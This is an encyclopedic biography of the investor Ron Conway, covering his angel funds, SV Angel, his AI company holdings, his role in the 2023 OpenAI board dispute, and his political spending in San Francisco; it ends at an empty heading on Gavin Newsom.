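# Ron Conway: angel investor, Democratic donor and opponent of state AI safety bills

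## From selling computers to angel investing, 1973 to 2005

Ron Conway (born 1951) is a San Francisco investor who was an early investor in Google, Facebook, Twitter and Airbnb. He also gives heavily to Democratic politicians, and since 2024 he has opposed state AI safety bills and funded a political committee that attacks candidates who support them. In both investing and politics he works largely through people he knows, a network he began building while selling computers.

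An angel investor is a person who puts their own money into very young companies in return for a share of them. *The Godfather of Silicon Valley*, journalist Gary Rivlin's 2001 book about Conway, traces the word "angel" to Broadway, where it was a flattering name for the rich people who paid for shows. Conway told the design company ZURB, in an interview titled *Investing with the Godfather of Silicon Valley*, that angels back "raw" startups, meaning those with four people or fewer. A venture capital fund, by contrast, is a pool of outside investors' money that professional managers invest in private companies for a fee and a share of the profit. Both angels and venture funds may invest in a seed round, a startup's first formal sale of shares to investors. Conway has done both kinds of investing. The two funds he ran from 1998 to 2005 were called Angel Investors but were effectively venture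 funds.

Some of his political money has gone to super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. An independent expenditure is spending for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign.

### National Semiconductor, Altos and Personal Training Systems

Conway earned a degree in political science at San Jose State University and in 1973 joined the chip maker National Semiconductor, where he worked in marketing. In 1979 he moved to Altos Computer Systems, which made small business computers that several people could use at once.

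Accounts of Conway's role at Altos differ. *Ron Conway*, a biography page from the charity Swords to Plowshares, lists him as "co-founder, President and CEO" from 1979 to 1990. In an August 2010 talk to prospective angels, which Xconomy published as *Angel Investing* (2010), he said that he "started" the company and took it public. He made a more modest claim two months later in a talk to would-be founders, which Mattheij transcribed in *Ron Conway*. There he said that he "helped co-found" Altos in 1979 and ran its sales, travelling 80% of the time to bring in orders.

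David Jackson and Roger Vass founded Altos at the end of 1977, and within fifteen months it was selling at a rate of $5 million a year, according to *Altos Advert*, a short history attached to a 1978 magazine advertisement. *Ron Conway is a Silicon Valley startup's best friend*, a Fortune profile (Helft, 2012), gives the fullest chronology. Conway joined the founding team in 1979 as vice president of sales, left in 1985, returned as chief executive in 1988 at the founder's request, and sold the company to the Taiwanese computer maker Acer in 1990. This explains most of the disagreement between sources. "President and CEO" fits only his last two years there, and accounts that have him at Altos continuously from 1979 to 1990 omit his absence from 1985 to 1988. "Co-founder" is a generous title for an early head of sales who arrived after the first products had shipped.

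Altos raised $59 million when it listed on Nasdaq in 1982, making Conway, who was then running its sales force, a multimillionaire. He was later in charge of the company when it posted its first annual loss, of $5 million, in the year to June 1989. Acer bought Altos for $94 million, mainly to get its American distribution. Even so, Conway told Helft, "Technically, I never had to work after Altos."

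Conway bought a majority stake in Personal Training Systems, which made software tutorials, and ran it as chief executive from 1991 to 1995. SmartForce, a training company that later became part of SkillSoft, acquired Personal Training Systems.

### The Angel Investors funds

Conway started investing in startups around 1994, at first with Ben Rosen, the chairman of Compaq Computer. They decided to back only internet companies, which Conway later called the most significant decision he made as an investor. They invested in a couple of dozen of them alongside other investors. A $4 million fund followed in 1997. By 1998 Conway was making about one investment a month and wanted to write larger checks than his own money allowed.

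Angel Investors I opened in December 1998 and had $30 million within two months. Most accounts say Angel Investors II raised $150 million by the end of 1999, but Buyouts Insider's *CSFB To Buy Angel Portfolio*, which drew on leaked fund documents, gives $125 million and a closing in 2000. Conway looked for backers who could also find him deals. Helft describes him courting people who had just grown rich at Amazon, eBay and Yahoo, on the understanding that they would point him to the best new companies. Celebrities also invested, including Shaquille O'Neal, Arnold Schwarzenegger, Tiger Woods and Henry Kissinger. Some of the technology companies in which the fund held shares also held stakes in the fund. Kirkus Reviews' *The Godfather of Silicon Valley* treats this as a sign of how little Silicon Valley cared about conflicts of interest.

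Rising startup prices made room for such a fund. By Rivlin's figures, a quarter of an early-stage startup cost a venture firm about $1 million in 1995 and between $5 million and $8 million by 1999. Most venture firms stopped looking at deals worth less than a few million dollars, and founders who needed less turned to angels. Conway was therefore raising his largest fund when startup prices were the highest they had ever been.

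Conway invested in 240 startups in less than three years, more than anyone else in the Valley, according to *The Godfather Of Silicon Valley*, a page on Rivlin's website that looks back at the book. If the two funds had spread their entire $180 million over those startups, the average investment would have been $750,000. Angels usually write much smaller checks. Helft gives Conway's range in 2012 as $50,000 to $200,000.

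### Google, PayPal, Ask Jeeves and Napster

The story of the Google investment comes almost entirely from Conway, who told it on stage in 2010 and 2011 with the same main points. At a black-tie holiday party in Atherton, he ran into David Cheriton, a Stanford computer scientist and a backer of his fund, and asked whether the department had produced any good companies lately. Cheriton mentioned a search engine called BackRub, which ranked web pages by how many others linked to them. Conway already owned shares in Ask Jeeves, a search site, and thought he knew enough about the business to see the value of the idea. *Super Angel Ron Conway Talks About Entrepreneurship, Early Google and Facebook* (Thoeny, 2011) transcribes the fuller version, in which he heard of the company in December but had to wait until May to meet its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, because they had all the angel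 money they needed.

By then Google's founders were raising their first round from venture firms. They wanted a partnership with Yahoo, so they agreed to let Conway buy shares if he helped bring in Sequoia Capital, a Yahoo investor. He knew Sequoia well because it had funded Altos and its founder had sat on the Altos board. He also made friends with Salar Kamangar, the young employee who was allocating the shares. Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins, another leading venture firm, both invested at a price that valued Google at $75 million, and Conway got his shares. By his own figure, in Mattheij's transcript, investors in that round made about $400 for every dollar they put in.

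Two other holdings paid off sooner. PayPal, the online payments company, went public in 2002, and eBay bought it the same year. Ask Jeeves also went public, and the media group IAC bought it in 2005.

Napster, which let people copy music from one another's computers, was for a while the most famous of these companies, but its investors gained little from it beyond the people they met. Conway has blamed egos at the record companies and among Napster's investors, most recently in *Silicon Valley investing legend Ron Conway on the lessons learned from Napster* (Jenkins, 2020). His 2010 talk suggests a simpler cause, the company's loss in federal court. Its co-founder Shawn Fanning, then 19, concluded that the lawsuit had probably finished Napster and began planning his next company. Conway backed that one and each of Fanning's later ventures. Napster's other founder, Sean Parker, later led him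 to Facebook.

### How one winner can pay for the rest

Conway calls angel investing a "hits" business. According to Jenkins's report, he told an audience that about 60% of his companies go out of business, another 30% may return the original stake, and the remaining 10% to 20% have to cover all the losses. A decade earlier he had put the failures at about a third, according to Scott Kraft's Los Angeles Times profile, reproduced in Isegoria's *Start-ups’ best friend* (2010).

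This example uses the 2020 failure rates, and the other numbers are invented. An investor puts $100,000 into each of 100 startups, $10 million in all. Each startup is worth $5 million after the investment, so each check buys 2% of the company.

| Outcome | Companies | Invested | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes out of business | 60 | $6.0 million | $0 |
| Returns the stake | 30 | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
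| Triples the stake | 9 | $0.9 million | $2.7 million |
| Large winner | 1 | $0.1 million | $16.4 million |
| Total | 100 | $10.0 million | $22.1 million |

The winner's line depends on dilution, the fall in an early investor's percentage as the company sells new shares. Suppose the winner raises money four more times, and each time the new shares make up 20% of the enlarged company. An early investor who buys no more shares keeps 80% of their previous percentage each time, so a 2% stake falls to 1.6%, then 1.28%, then 1.02%, and finally 0.82%. If the company then lists at $2 billion, the stake is worth $16.4 million, compared with $40 million without dilution.

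Without the winner, the other 99 companies return $5.7 million, or 57 cents for each dollar in the whole portfolio. A middling success would not make up the difference, because the hundredth company has to reach a value of about $525 million for the investor to get the $10 million back, even before any fund manager's fee. An investor of this kind therefore loses far more by missing the one large winner than by backing a few more failures, which is the best argument for buying into so many companies. The strategy works only if one of them becomes that winner and the investor has not overpaid for the other 99.

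### The crash and the returns

The Nasdaq began to fall in March 2000, soon after the larger fund had filled. Rivlin's book, subtitled *Ron Conway and the Fall of the Dot-coms*, came out in September 2001. It portrays Conway as a gifted salesman who knew almost nothing about technology and whose assistant printed out his e-mail so he could write replies on it. It describes his investments in websites for veterinary supplies, weight loss and maternity goods, and in a shopping site whose search engine was supposed to detect the buyer's mood. At the end of the book, Conway hopes only to get people their money back. Rivlin later wrote that Conway had "impeccably poor timing". Techdirt's *Sells Out, Angel Investors Lose Out On The Hype Cycle* (2005) summarized his strategy as "invest in the hype".

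Rivlin wrote three years before Google went public in August 2004, so he could not count the funds' most important holding. How far Google rescued the funds is less certain than the legend suggests. Conway would not disclose his returns to Helft, but Helft wrote that Ask Jeeves, PayPal and above all Google pulled the funds "out of the red". Kraft reported in 2010 that investors in the second fund had broken even and those in the first had tripled their money, compared with a 12% gain for venture funds as a whole over the same period as the first fund.

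The leaked documents contradict him on the second fund. Buyouts Insider reported that Angel Investors told its backers in an April 2005 e-mail that the fund had been unable to return more than 52% of their capital. The partners expected only about $5 million more from the remaining portfolio, because later financings had diluted the fund's shares and removed its right to be paid before other shareholders in a sale. They urged the backers to accept the bank Credit Suisse First Boston's offer of about $7.8 million for the portfolio.

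The e-mail is better evidence of the fund's position in 2005, since the fund had no reason to understate its results to the people it owed. Kraft may have been valuing the same Google shares at a later and much higher price; he added that investors who had kept theirs did significantly better. Conway's figure of $400 for every dollar needs the same caution. At that rate, a stake of $162,500 would have produced $65 million, which is 52% of a $125 million fund, without any return from PayPal or other investments. Either the second fund owned very little of Google or it valued its shares at a far lower price than the one Conway had in mind in 2010.

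Conway's first two funds together roughly broke even, going by the two most usable figures. A first fund of $30 million that tripled would have paid out $90 million, and a second fund of $125 million that returned 52% of its capital would have paid out $65 million, for a total of $155 million on $155 million invested. If the second fund was really $150 million, the pair returned about 93 cents on the dollar. Kraft's profile is the only source for the tripling, so this is a rough estimate, but it doesn't support describing Conway as either a ruined speculator or a skilled picker of winners.

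The Google investment shows Conway's access to deals. A backer told him about the company early, and he could offer an introduction to Sequoia in return for a place in the round. The investment also doesn't settle whether he could choose companies, since he had put money into more than 200 others and turned down Salesforce, the business software company, which he has called the deal he regrets most. His defenders tend to stress his access too. *Ron Conway Explained*, from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, praises a network that is "always on", though the firm is hardly neutral, since Conway had invested in it and its co-founder Marc Andreessen had invested with him.

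Conway announced in 2004 that Angel Investors would make no new investments. By then he was already investing in startups again, this time with his own money.

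## SV Angel and its investments, from Facebook to AI companies

After Angel Investors, Conway's personal investing grew into SV Angel, a San Francisco firm that buys small stakes in many startups. It made him one of the best-known "super angels", angel investors who also raise a small fund from others and make many seed investments.

### Founding dates and funds

From 2006 to 2009, Conway made most of his investments through Baseline Ventures, Steve Anderson's seed firm. He split SV Angel off from Baseline in 2009 and built it up with David Lee, a former Google executive who had also worked at Baseline. In 2010 he set out to raise $10 million, which VentureBeat described as SV Angel's first outside capital.

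That is why 2009 is the usual founding date. The other common date, 2005, probably comes from the end of the Angel Investors funds, after which Conway invested only his own money. Primack (2015), in *What's really behind the SV Angel shakeup?*, puts the launch with Lee at about 2007, and the timeline on SV Angel's website starts in 1992. Facebook started in 2004 and Twitter in 2006, so a firm founded in 2009 can claim early bets on them only if it counts Conway's personal investments as its own.

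The fund sizes below come from VentureBeat's 2010 report, VentureBeat's *SV Angel is raising a fifth, $70M fund* (2014), Marinova's *Why Prominent Seed Firm SV Angel Will Not Raise a New Fund* (2018), and the investment data company Dakota (2025).

| Fund | Year | Size |
|---|---|---|
| First outside capital | 2010 | $10 million (target) |
| Second | 2010 | $20 million |
| Third | 2011 | $40 million |
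| Fourth | 2012 | $40 million |
| Fifth | 2014 | $70 million (target) |
| Sixth | 2016 | $53 million |
| Growth I | 2022 | $269 million |
| Growth II | 2025 | $330 million |

The first two rows may describe the same fund. VentureBeat's 2014 list includes a first fund of unknown size in 2008 and only one fund in 2010, so the $10 million target may have grown to $20 million.

In June 2018 Conway and his son Topher announced that they would raise no new fund and would invest their own money, in checks of $25,000 to $100,000. Three partners left. The firm explained that thousands of investors now competed for seed rounds and that many wanted larger stakes and proof that customers were using the product. Marinova cites figures from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, showing that about two-thirds of the 2017 deals it analyzed were between $1 million and $5 million. Only about 5% were between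 $500,000 and $900,000, once the typical range for a seed round. Venture firms had left small deals to angels like Conway in the 1990s, but by 2018 large investors had returned to early-stage investing.

SV Angel returned to outside investors in 2022 with its first growth fund. A growth fund buys into companies that have already raised several rounds, and SV Angel had previously made such investments through pools that were each set up for a single deal. Dakota reports that 94 investors committed to the second growth fund within two weeks. Together, the two growth funds raised about $600 million, more than two and a half times what all the seed funds in the table sought or raised. Measured by outside money, SV Angel is now mainly a later-stage investor, although it is best known for seed investing.

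### How SV Angel chooses and helps companies

SV Angel judges a startup by its founders more than its product. Conway told Cannon (2016), who interviewed him for the startup school Y Combinator, that the founders' characteristics matter more than anything else about a company. *Early Google Investor* (Rao, 2015) reports that he looks for determination because Facebook and Twitter took four years to start doing well. He also said that everyone at SV Angel was by then 30 or younger, and that they evaluated and picked the founders.

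In 2011, SV Angel joined the Russian investor Yuri Milner in offering money to every startup that went through Y Combinator, according to Institutional Investor's *SV Angel Investor To Raise $40M Fund*. Each startup could have $150,000 as convertible debt, a loan that turns into shares when the company next raises money.

Next comes a small check, which leaves money for many other companies. Time put Conway's total at more than 600 startups by 2013.

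The firm then offers help, mostly introductions to customers, partners and later investors. In an unsigned tribute, *A note about Ron Conway*, a partner who worked there from 2009 to 2018 remembers Conway calling the firm "a service business" at their final job interview. Staff went with him from meeting to meeting, took notes and did the follow-up.

In 2010, Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Ben Horowitz described the rules of Conway's network on the venture firm's website, a16z. Members need a real relationship with Conway, must respond when he calls on them, and must stay in good standing with him. The simplest way to join is to take his money. A founder who accepts a small check can therefore ask for favors from people who owe Conway favors, and will have to do favors in return.

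Horowitz gives the example of Tellme, which sold voice services over the telephone. After the dot-com crash it was about to lose its biggest potential customer, a large telecom company that planned to sign with a competitor that week. David Weiden, a Tellme executive, had already appealed to the president of the division and used up his venture investors' contacts. Some time after 11 p.m. he wrote to Conway, whom he had never met and whose investment was "quite small", and asked for an in-person meeting with the telecom company's chief executive within days. Conway replied "AM ON IT" in about two minutes and had arranged the meeting by morning. Tellme won a contract worth at least $10 million, which led to one worth at least $100 million, and Microsoft later bought the company for about $800 million.

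### What the access is worth

Conway can't have earned much directly from the rescue. If, for example, he owned 0.5% of Tellme when Microsoft bought it, and his call added $200 million to the price, his share of the gain would have been $1 million.

Conway benefits from such favors mainly because they lead to new deals. He told Jenkins that he stood by the founders of the first company he invested in and that they recommended him to others. Founders, he said, "all talk to each other" about which investors are useful. This suits angel investing, which depends on backing the one company that pays for all the rest, because a grateful founder may lead him to it.

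Tellme is a single case, and Horowitz chose it to recommend Conway, a business partner. He disclosed that he had invested in Conway's new fund and that Conway's son Ronny worked for Horowitz's firm. Weiden also credits Tellme's venture investors and says only that he is "not sure" the company would have survived without Conway. A proper test would compare SV Angel's companies with similar ones that had other backers. Conway estimates that about 60% of his companies fail, which suggests that introductions seldom save a business whose product doesn't sell.

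A small stake also gives an investor little power to replace the chief executive, block a sale or set the price of the next round. Conway can phone the people who have those powers, but they can ignore him.

### Facebook, Twitter and Airbnb

Sean Parker of Napster led Conway to Facebook and was Facebook's president in 2004 and 2005, so Conway may have invested in those years. Marinova lists Facebook, Twitter and Airbnb as early SV Angel bets but doesn't say when or how any of the investments came about, or how large the stakes were. Conway still considered Google his most successful investment when he spoke to Jenkins in 2020, eight years after Facebook went public.

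Conway owned part of Twitter by early 2010, when VentureBeat listed it among his "real-time" investments, along with bit.ly, CoTweet, TwitVid, Kyte.tv and Factery. He had predicted that real-time services would be a market of at least $1 billion within three years. Twitter was by far the biggest success of the six. An interest in real-time services would not have been enough to single out Twitter, but Conway had a stake in it because he invested in all six.

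Airbnb went through Y Combinator in 2009, the year SV Angel became a separate firm. The best clue to the value of SV Angel's Airbnb stake is from a lawsuit, in which Lee said in 2017 that he expected another $15 million to $20 million once companies like Airbnb went public. The holdings were therefore valuable, but SV Angel's stake can't be calculated from that figure because it covers several companies and only Lee's share.

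### Angelgate

Conway's business depends on founders believing he is on their side, and a scandal in September 2010 put that at risk. Michael Arrington, editor of the technology news site TechCrunch, wrote that he had been turned away from a private gathering of super angels at Bin 38, a San Francisco wine bar. He said they had discussed how to hold down startup valuations and shut out other investors. A lower valuation means founders give up more of their company for the same money. Reuters' *Investor Conspiracy Theory grips Silicon Valley* (2010) reported strongly worded denials.

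Conway emailed the attendees, including Lee, declaring "my total disagreement with your values and motives for being investors". *Super-angels must be "making a buck"* (Primack, 2010) published part of the email. Dave McClure, another attendee, complained in a message he accidentally posted on Twitter that Conway was throwing the group "under a bus" even though Lee had come to both meetings. Conway's email also showed that he was angry that Lee had attended without realizing what the meetings were for, according to VentureBeat.

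Primack later found from SEC documents that Lee had owned at least 75% of SV Angel since March 2010. Conway had therefore denounced a meeting attended by the majority owner of the firm he was known for. The email may have been sincere, but it was also the obvious way to protect his reputation with founders. He doesn't seem to have lost his place among investors. Days later he sat on a conference panel with McClure and Chris Sacca, an investor who had publicly disagreed with him. McClure's T-shirt read "I was at Bin 38 and all I got was this lousy valuation," according to the Los Angeles Times' *'AngelGate' disrupts TechCrunch conference but no 'Jerry Springer' moment* (2010).

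### The split with David Lee

Conway said in 2012 that SV Angel "is David's fund". David Lee moved to Los Angeles late that year and resigned in May 2015, effective immediately, officially to spend more time with his family. *Behind the SV Angel Breakup* (Primack, 2016) gives a less friendly account, based largely on what Conway had told the funds' investors. In this account, Lee had spent less time in Silicon Valley than he had promised, and early in 2015 he said he did not want to join the next fund. Conway, who took no salary and had paid little attention to the firm's structure, then finally read the details of how it was set up.

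Conway found that Lee owned the management company, which collected the funds' fees, and had used fee waivers. Fund managers usually have to put some of their own money into a fund. With a waiver, they give up fees instead, and the fund counts that amount as their investment. Conway said this had effectively paid Lee more than the firm's $250,000 salary cap. But the waivers were in fund documents that lawyers had approved and Conway had signed. Conway never alleged fraud, but he told investors that Lee had breached his trust. Under a confidential settlement, Lee agreed to repay some of the disputed money indirectly. Lee told Primack that he had left for his family and stood by everything he did at the firm.

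Lee sued in the fall of 2017. According to Axios' *Ron Conway sued by former venture capital partner* (2017), he claimed about $3.5 million under the settlement and also asked the court to rule on the later payments. Conway called the claims "meritless". One of the funds' investors told Primack they would back either man again. But the dispute suggests a weakness in how Conway works. He relied on a personal relationship to run a firm that someone else legally controlled, and did not check the paperwork until the relationship failed.

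### AI companies

SV Angel's reported AI holdings include OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, and the French developer Mistral. F4 Fund's investor directory also lists the chatbot maker Character.AI, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the chip maker Cerebras, without dates or amounts. Dakota adds World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional space; Kumo.AI, which makes predictions from business data; and two growth investments, the robotics company Skild AI and the data company Databricks. One of the newest investments is in Yutori, which makes AI agents. The startup database Teaserclub lists it in *SV Angel* as a 2025 seed investment.

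Many investors own shares in rival AI developers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a PitchBook count of at least 95 investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The size of a stake matters far more than whether an investor holds shares in both. The newspaper reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a value of up to $2 trillion. At that price, a 0.01% stake would be worth $200 million, almost as much as SV Angel's seed funds raised from outsiders in total. Conway's personal gain would also depend on whose money bought the shares, because most of a fund's profit belongs to its investors. Without knowing the size of the stake and who funded it, nobody can say how much he stands to gain from the companies that AI laws would regulate.

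### The 2023 dispute at OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. In a post on X that day, quoted by Fortune (2023), Conway called the firing a "Board coup" and compared it to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985. OpenAI's investors had no vote because the board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

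Conway then worked to bring Altman back to OpenAI. NDTV names him among a small group of executives who advised Altman and called the board to negotiate. Altman first thought of starting another AI company. *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Conway and Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, helped talk him out of it. About 770 employees threatened to quit, and Altman was back in charge five days after his removal.

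Altman wrote in January 2025 that he was "reasonably confident OpenAI would have fallen apart without their help", referring to Conway and Chesky. But he was a grateful friend describing his own rescue, and the staff's threat to leave put more pressure on the board than any telephone call could. Chesky's role is easier to trace than Conway's, because he was a friend of Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, and helped broker talks between the two sides. Conway's clearest contribution was helping Altman stay focused on getting his job back, though others had the power to reinstate him.

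### Who runs SV Angel now

Ron Conway's sons, Topher and Ronny, lead SV Angel's investing and management as managing partners. A third managing partner, Ashvin Bachireddy, runs the growth fund, according to SV Angel. In April 2026 Ron Conway disclosed that he had cancer and would step back from some daily duties during about a year of treatment, the local news site Hoodline reported in *S.F. Power Broker Ron Conway Vows To Fight After Rare Cancer Reveal* (2026). He planned to keep working with the firm's founders, according to Om.co's *Wishes for Ron Conway* (2026).

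## Political money and influence in San Francisco and the Democratic Party

Conway became involved in San Francisco politics late, after years of supporting Republicans. As a teenager he worked on Richard Nixon's 1968 presidential campaign, and at 21 he joined the city council of Atherton, a wealthy Silicon Valley town. He gave $50,000 to George W. Bush's 2000 campaign, and $90,000 to Arnold Schwarzenegger's committees and the California Republican Party in 2005 and 2006, according to the San Francisco Bay Guardian, a left-wing weekly hostile to him. The Intercept's *Ron Conway, San Francisco’s Tech Kingmaker, Quietly Attends Jeb Bush Fundraiser* (2015) reports that he switched from Republican to independent in 2012. The Bay Guardian puts the switch in early 2011, but NBC Bay Area still described him as a registered Republican just before the November 2011 election.

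Conway gives money directly to candidates, within legal limits, and pays for independent expenditures, which have no limit. He also organizes other technology executives to give, lobby or sign letters, and has personal access to officials. People who call him influential often mean different parts of this. Public records include his gifts but usually not his private conversations. A favorable decision after a gift is weak evidence by itself that the gift changed the outcome, because Conway may have given to the official for already agreeing with him.

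### Ed Lee's 2011 campaign

Ed Lee, a longtime city official, became interim mayor in January 2011 after Gavin Newsom left to become lieutenant governor. When Lee ran for a full term that fall, Conway could legally give Lee's campaign only $500. Conway put $151,000 into San Franciscans for Jobs and Good Government, an independent committee he had formed to elect Lee, according to *Independent groups pour big bucks into SF mayor's race* (2011).

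Most of the committee's money came from donors other than Conway. *Ed Lee leads in fundraising among mayoral hopefuls* (2011) reported $569,000 by October, including $50,000 from a Morgan Stanley banker, $30,000 from a health workers' union and $25,000 from Mark Pincus, head of the online game company Zynga. Shih's October 2012 Reuters report, *In San Francisco, tech investor leads a political makeover*, put the final total at almost $700,000. The usual figure is about $600,000. By any of these figures, Conway gave roughly a quarter. He also got a production company to make a music video in which MC Hammer, the technology executive Marissa Mayer and a San Francisco Giants pitcher danced on his roof. Shih wrote that the video drowned out the other candidates' advertising.

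Lee's official campaign raised and spent $1.7 million, and NBC Bay Area reported close to another $1 million from independent committees. Conway's committee therefore supplied roughly a quarter of the money behind Lee, who was already mayor, but that doesn't show Lee would have lost without it. The Marina Times quotes a 2012 speech in which Conway recalled telling a business group that they must take the city back from progressives. "Ed Lee got elected mayor, and we have taken our city back," he said.

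### Business taxes and sf.citi

Critics often cite the tax break for Twitter, in which Conway held shares. San Francisco had a 1.5% payroll tax that also applied to employees' stock gains when a company went public. Twitter was considering a move to nearby Brisbane. In 2011 the city offered Twitter and other companies six years of relief from the tax if they moved to Mid-Market, a struggling downtown neighborhood (Fortune, 2016).

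Conway's donations came after this decision, so they can't have bought it. Shih reports that Conway's alliance with Lee began that year, and that Lee impressed him by pushing the exemption through. The Intercept calls Conway a "key champion" of the change but doesn't describe what he did for it. Lee defended the tax break to Fortune (2014) by pointing to the city's unemployment rate, which had fallen from 9.5% to 5.1%. That drop doesn't show how much was due to the tax break rather than the wider technology boom.

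According to Shih, about 50 business representatives met at City Hall in April 2012 to discuss Lee's next tax change, a plan to tax companies on their gross receipts instead of their payrolls. A startup with a $10 million payroll and no revenue would have owed $150,000 a year under the payroll tax and nothing under a tax on receipts. The plan also exempted the proceeds of stock market listings and raised taxes on finance, insurance and real estate companies by about 30%. When the head of the Chamber of Commerce argued against it, Conway cut him off and said that older businesses "need to get on board," according to four people present.

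They did come to support the plan. Conway spent $275,000 on the campaign for the measure, Proposition E, and voters approved it that November. He may well have helped weaken the opposition, but Lee had proposed the plan before the meeting. A landlords' representative told Shih that his group had negotiated with the city for a fair rate and didn't want to fight its own tenants. The evidence therefore shows that Conway helped Lee's plan pass, but not that it would have failed without him.

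Earlier in 2012 Conway had founded the San Francisco Citizens Initiative for Technology and Innovation, or sf.citi, to organize technology companies in city politics. By 2015 The Intercept considered it the city's dominant technology trade association. The press archive on the sf.citi website lists coverage of a video promoting Proposition E and of civic projects such as an app for the city's bus system. Shih reports that sf.citi paid for a trial of a bus app whose developers lacked the money for it.

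Conway told Shih that he hoped to create "a few hundred" technology jobs paying $50,000 to $80,000 for longtime residents and the unemployed. The Bay Guardian objected that the group's agenda left out homelessness and poverty. Conway answered in a statement to the newspaper that technology companies shared responsibility for the city's problems, and that he and sf.citi had backed measures for parks, City College and affordable housing.

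Estimates of Conway's local spending conflict. According to Gonzales (2015), a report by the labor coalition Jobs with Justice found that the technology industry gave $3.6 million to San Francisco campaigns from 2004 to 2015, and that 26% of it, or about $940,000, came from Conway. The Bay Guardian reports that he spent more than $1 million on the 2011 and 2012 elections alone, so the two probably counted different kinds of contributions.

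### Airbnb and access to the mayor

Lee's record on Airbnb, another Conway investment, also raised questions of favoritism. In 2012 the city treasurer, José Cisneros, ruled that the company was responsible for the 14% hotel tax. The San Francisco Bay Guardian reported that Cisneros did so despite Lee's public lobbying for Airbnb, and that the Mayor's Office criticized the treasurer. When a radio host pressed Lee about the unpaid tax, the paper reported, he replied that Airbnb was "making arguments, like any business would."

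In October 2014 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 7 to 4 to legalize most of Airbnb's business in San Francisco. 48 Hills, a local news site critical of Conway, attributes some of those votes to his political spending, but acknowledges that every supervisor had heard from constituents who liked the service and earned money from it. The following year Conway emailed his portfolio companies advice on how to vote, including against Proposition F, which would have restricted short-term rentals. He didn't mention his stake in Airbnb, according to Business Insider's *Here's how Ron Conway wants his companies to vote*.

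In late 2016 the supervisors passed a 60-day annual cap on short-term rentals, and Lee vetoed it. He promised that a working group would propose better rules by the end of February 2017, but SFist (2017) reported no sign of the group when the deadline passed. The veto helped Airbnb, in which Conway, Lee's largest backer, had invested. But Lee had supported companies like Airbnb since at least 2012, and there is no direct evidence that Conway asked for the veto.

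Conway had unusual access to Lee. City Hall insiders told Shih that staff gave Conway's calls the highest priority, and in May 2012 the two men and their families had a three-hour dinner for Lee's 60th birthday. *Mayor Lee’s secret meeting with corporate CEO’s to discuss the city’s future* (Redmond, 2013) describes an invitation to a private lunch with the mayor that Conway and Salesforce were to co-host, open only to chief executives and senior executives.

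Conway's access didn't always bring results. Two people told Shih that he had pressed officials to repaint curbs so that employees of Pinterest, a social media company he had backed, could park near its offices. The city refused. Conway denied that this had happened.

Lee defended the relationship, telling Shih that technology had supplied 13,000 of the city's 25,000 new jobs in the previous two years and that "we have to work with the new jobs creators." Conway praised Lee as a consensus builder and said they were both too busy to socialize often. Lee also asked Conway for help with city projects. Conway gave $100,000 to a campaign for park bonds and $25,000 to a schools charity that Lee had founded.

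### The Chiu race and other local campaigns

In 2012 Conway and his wife, Gayle, gave $69,000 to a committee opposing Christina Olague, a supervisor whom Lee had appointed. She had since broken with Lee on several issues, including his attempt to remove Sheriff Ross Mirkarimi, who had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor in a domestic violence case. Olague lost her seat. Former mayor Art Agnos told the Bay Guardian that the campaign was meant to punish her and warn other politicians, but the newspaper found Conway's motive hard to establish.

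A larger campaign in 2014 ran advertisements attacking Supervisor David Campos for the same vote to keep Sheriff Mirkarimi in office. Campos was running against Supervisor David Chiu for a seat in the State Assembly. Redmond (2014), in *Billionaire trying to buy 17th Assembly District race*, found that Gayle Conway was the first donor to a new anti-Campos committee, giving $49,000. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who had also invested in Airbnb, later added $200,000, according to SFBay's *Campos supporters protest attack ads*.

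48 Hills puts the independent expenditure by Conway and Hoffman at $685,000 in all. Some accounts wrongly describe this as a donation to Chiu.

Chiu won a close race. Tim Redmond, the editor of 48 Hills, credited Conway's money for the victory in *The politics of Ron Conway’s torture tweets* (2014). Two months earlier, he had suspected in *Is the tech-mogul attack on Campos backfiring?* (2014) that the attacks were hurting Chiu, as domestic violence survivors protested outside Chiu's headquarters. Neither article measures the advertisements' effect on voters. Chiu had written the Airbnb law before he won the seat, so the money may have been a reward for a position he already held.

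Conway was less successful in 2015, when he backed Julie Christensen, another supervisor whom Lee had appointed, and she lost to Aaron Peskin, a progressive. Mission Local reported that Lee, his chief of staff and Conway met with a group of regular political donors that April. Several people there recalled a warning that anyone who gave to Peskin could expect trouble in everyday dealings with the city. They also said Conway offered to donate to their preferred causes if they gave to Christensen, which would have helped hide his role in the race. The witnesses are unnamed, and it is unclear from their account who gave the warning.

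### London Breed and Daniel Lurie

Lee died on December 12, 2017, and London Breed, the president of the Board of Supervisors, became acting mayor. The supervisors could choose someone else to serve until the June election. Emails that Mission Local obtained show Conway introduced Breed to New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, three days after Lee's death. On December 18, Conway wrote to Breed and two advisers that Supervisor Mark Farrell had been "very noncommittal" when they spoke, so Conway had asked to see Farrell in person. 48 Hills (2018) cites a San Francisco Examiner report that Conway had contacted moderate supervisors.

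Conway's lobbying for Breed, his best-documented attempt to change a city decision, failed on January 23, 2018, when six supervisors made Farrell mayor. Hillary Ronen, one of the progressives, accused Conway in a speech at the meeting of extorting her colleagues. The published emails show him lobbying for Breed but contain no threat. Mission Local reports that progressives used his lobbying as a reason to replace Breed, so his support may have cost her some votes.

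Conway told the San Francisco Chronicle that March that national issues were taking all his time, although he had sent a fundraising appeal for Breed in January. His wife later gave $200,500 to a committee that attacked one of Breed's opponents, Jane Kim. Breed won the June election, but that doesn't show how much the money helped.

Conway's dealings with Daniel Lurie, who became mayor in January 2025, are much less publicly documented. Both opposed sending the National Guard to San Francisco that October, but the city's leaders were united on the issue, so their agreement isn't evidence that Conway influenced Lurie.

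### Gavin Newsom

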